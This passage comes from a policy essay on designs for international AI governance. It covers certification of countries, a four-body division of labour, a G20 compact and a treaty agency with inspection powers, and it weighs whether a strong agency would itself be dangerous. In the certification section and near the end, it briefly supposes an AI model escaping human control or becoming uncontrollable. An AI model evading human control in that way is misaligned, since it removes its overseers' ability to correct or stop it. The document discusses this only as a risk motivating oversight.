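Other designs give an international body less power to abuse. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an organization that would certify countries, rather than companies or models, if their regulation of AI met international standards. Participating governments could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialized chips to them.

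Trager and colleagues borrow from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments supervise aviation safety but does not inspect every airline itself. Such an agency would not need to see every developer's code, and it could not shut down a model, because governments would do the enforcing. If the agency unfairly refused to certify Kenya, other countries could ignore the decision and keep trading with Kenya. Companies that lost business might also challenge an import ban in court, as Yassin Kadi challenged his asset freeze.

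Kenya's ability to resist would depend on who enforced the decision. If the European Union and the United States both closed their markets, support from smaller trading partners would help little. A careful Kenyan company would also suffer for its government's poor supervision. The organization could let such a company apply for separate approval, but would then have to assess individual companies, which the design was meant to avoid.

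Under a certification system, governments could resist an abusive agency more easily than they could make a timid one act. A timid agency might certify a powerful country that supervised its AI companies badly, because denying it a certificate would disrupt world trade. Other governments could impose their own restrictions, but these might not protect them, because a model that escaped human control in the certified country could cause harm abroad even if no one exported a product.

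*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four institutions that could divide the work a single agency might do. A commission would assess the science, as the IPCC does for climate change. A governance organization would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. A third body would give more countries access to advanced AI, and a fourth would bring leading researchers together to work on safety.

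These four bodies would need different checks. The commission could do little damage by itself if other scientists could challenge its findings. A body that distributed advanced models would need strict security and rules on who received them, since a thief or a favored government could misuse them. The safety project might need access to the most powerful models for its research, which would make it more dangerous than its purpose suggests. Keeping the institutions separate would prevent one executive from controlling research, access and enforcement at once. If governments closed one institution, the others could continue. But each body might blame another for a failure, and a small country would struggle to follow four sets of meetings.

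Some governments want to agree on common principles before creating any new agency. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has no founding treaty or permanent staff, so an agreement there would create no officials to dismiss or body to dissolve. Governments could stop following it. The independence of the checks would depend on who carried them out in each country and whether that country's government could fire them.

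### The argument that a strong agency is itself a danger

The weaker designs avoid some risks of abuse by leaving powerful countries free to do as they like. If one of those countries or its companies might build an AI that nobody can control, this is a serious defect. But someone can accept that the danger is real and still oppose an agency strong enough to stop it. The argument has three premises:

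1. To stop dangerous AI everywhere, an agency would need great powers over computing, research and the companies that do it.
2. Whoever controlled the agency would gain those powers and could use them for other purposes.
3. The known ways of checking international bodies are slow, or their strongest members can block them.

If all three are true, the agency might replace the danger of uncontrolled AI with the danger of uncontrolled officials or governments.

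The first premise looks right for an agency that has to prevent superintelligence. The draft treaty's technical body would know where the world's large clusters of AI chips were, see the code for every training run in the monitored range, and help police research that could make AI more capable. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) makes a similar point about any technology that a small group could use to devastate civilization. Preventing its use might require very intrusive policing within countries and effective governance among them, though Bostrom acknowledges that both could make tyranny worse.

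One reply is that the agency could have great powers within a narrow mandate. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that an international authority should concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide matters such as what an AI may say. The draft treaty partly follows this approach, since people could keep using existing models, and hobbyists and most small companies could train their own without permission.

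A narrow mandate may not stay narrow, however. If developers learn to get more from each chip, a limit that is safe today will be too high in a few years, and the agency will have to monitor smaller projects. Scher and colleagues expect that the restrictions on research may eventually expand too. The treaty could keep surveillance limited by requiring a fresh decision for each expansion and forbidding inspectors to pass on evidence of unrelated matters, such as the private messages of a government's critics. But the ban on passing on evidence protects people only if someone outside the agency can find out when an inspector breaks it.

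The second premise is less certain, because controlling an agency that can only forbid things is different from controlling a powerful AI. An inspectorate that developed no AI of its own could block everyone else's projects but could not build a superintelligence. Its staff would have no large training clusters and could not promise a corrupt government a better weapon. Barring such an agency from developing AI therefore seems to be one of the more useful limits on it.

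The limit is weaker if the agency can also make exceptions. Under the draft treaty, the technical body can authorize runs above the banned level for safety evaluations and other purposes that its head considers safe. Anyone who controlled both the ban and the exceptions could choose which company would have the world's most powerful AI. Two countries hold vetoes on the Council, which guards against this because neither would want an exception that helped only the other. An agency run by one dominant country would lack this protection.

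The technical body could also request copies of models during and after training, so it could misuse or lose a dangerous model even if it never built one. It could reduce this risk by testing models at the developer's site and leaving them there, although the developer might then tamper with the tests.

One objection to keeping inspectors out of development dates from 1946, when the Acheson–Lilienthal Report advised the US government on international control of atomic energy. The report argued that a purely policing agency would fail to attract good scientists and would fall behind the people it inspected, so it recommended that the international authority own and run the dangerous activities itself. AI inspectors would also struggle to keep up, and companies could offer them far more money and more interesting work. The AI agency could partly solve this by doing research on testing and borrowing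 specialists for short periods, though it would need to check their ties to their usual employers.

Rival vetoes offer another answer to the second premise, because no single government would control the agency. Caplan (2008) argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* that competition from freer countries puts pressure on dictatorships and that a world government would remove that pressure. An agency that the United States and China could each paralyze would be far from a world government, and their rivalry would make it hard for either to use the agency for its own ends.

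Although they are rivals, the American and Chinese governments might agree to use the treaty to keep other countries permanently behind in AI, or to give their own security services tools that they denied to everyone else. Each could also ignore the other's use of the system against its own citizens. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they expect less such risk than on the current path. Adding members with vetoes would make collusion harder, but it would also make it harder to tighten a limit that had become unsafe.

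The Kadi case and Russia's vetoes of two monitoring bodies support the third premise. An agency would do well to publish its reasons, because publishing them is much faster than a court case and needs no vote by members. If it refused a Brazilian company's project and approved a nearly identical American one, outside experts could notice within days. Where the evidence had to stay secret, reviewers with security clearance could check the public summary against it.

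Publicity does not force anyone to act, though. The draft treaty's thirty-day limit on emergency changes is stronger in one respect, because the changes lapse automatically and neither government can prevent that alone. The limit is a counterexample to the claim that the strongest members can block every quick check. But it only restrains an agency that does too much. It would not help if the agency failed to act against a dangerous project.

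An AI body's charter could include checks that its strongest members cannot block, but those members might then refuse to join. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version of the atomic energy plan to the UN. He insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union expected the United States and its allies to outvote it, and also objected that the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were in place. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because it needed Soviet agreement.

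The Soviet Union may have refused as much because it wanted a bomb as because of the voting rules, so its refusal does not prove that a treaty without vetoes is impossible. China and the United States are also closer in AI than the Soviet Union and the United States were in nuclear weapons in 1946, so neither would be asked to stop competing while far behind. Still, a country that expects to lose votes has reason to demand a veto. The founders may have to choose between giving the two leading countries vetoes and writing a treaty that at least one of them never signs.

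Even if all three premises are true, they do not show that governments should do without a strong agency, because going without one is also dangerous. A company or government that built a controllable superintelligence first could have more power than any inspectorate, with fewer people able to restrain it. If nobody could control the system, sanctions imposed afterwards would not help.

The choice depends partly on how likely each disaster is. Scher and colleagues cite many experts who put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent. Suppose a strong agency would cut this to 4 percent but add a 3 percent chance of a lasting global dictatorship. Someone who considered the two outcomes equally bad would accept the agency, because the total risk would fall from 10 percent to 7 percent. Someone who weighed the outcomes the same way, but put the original risk at 2 percent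 and expected the agency to halve it, would reject the agency because the total risk would rise to 4 percent. These two people could agree completely about how officials abuse power and still disagree about how dangerous AI is, and better voting rules would not resolve that disagreement.
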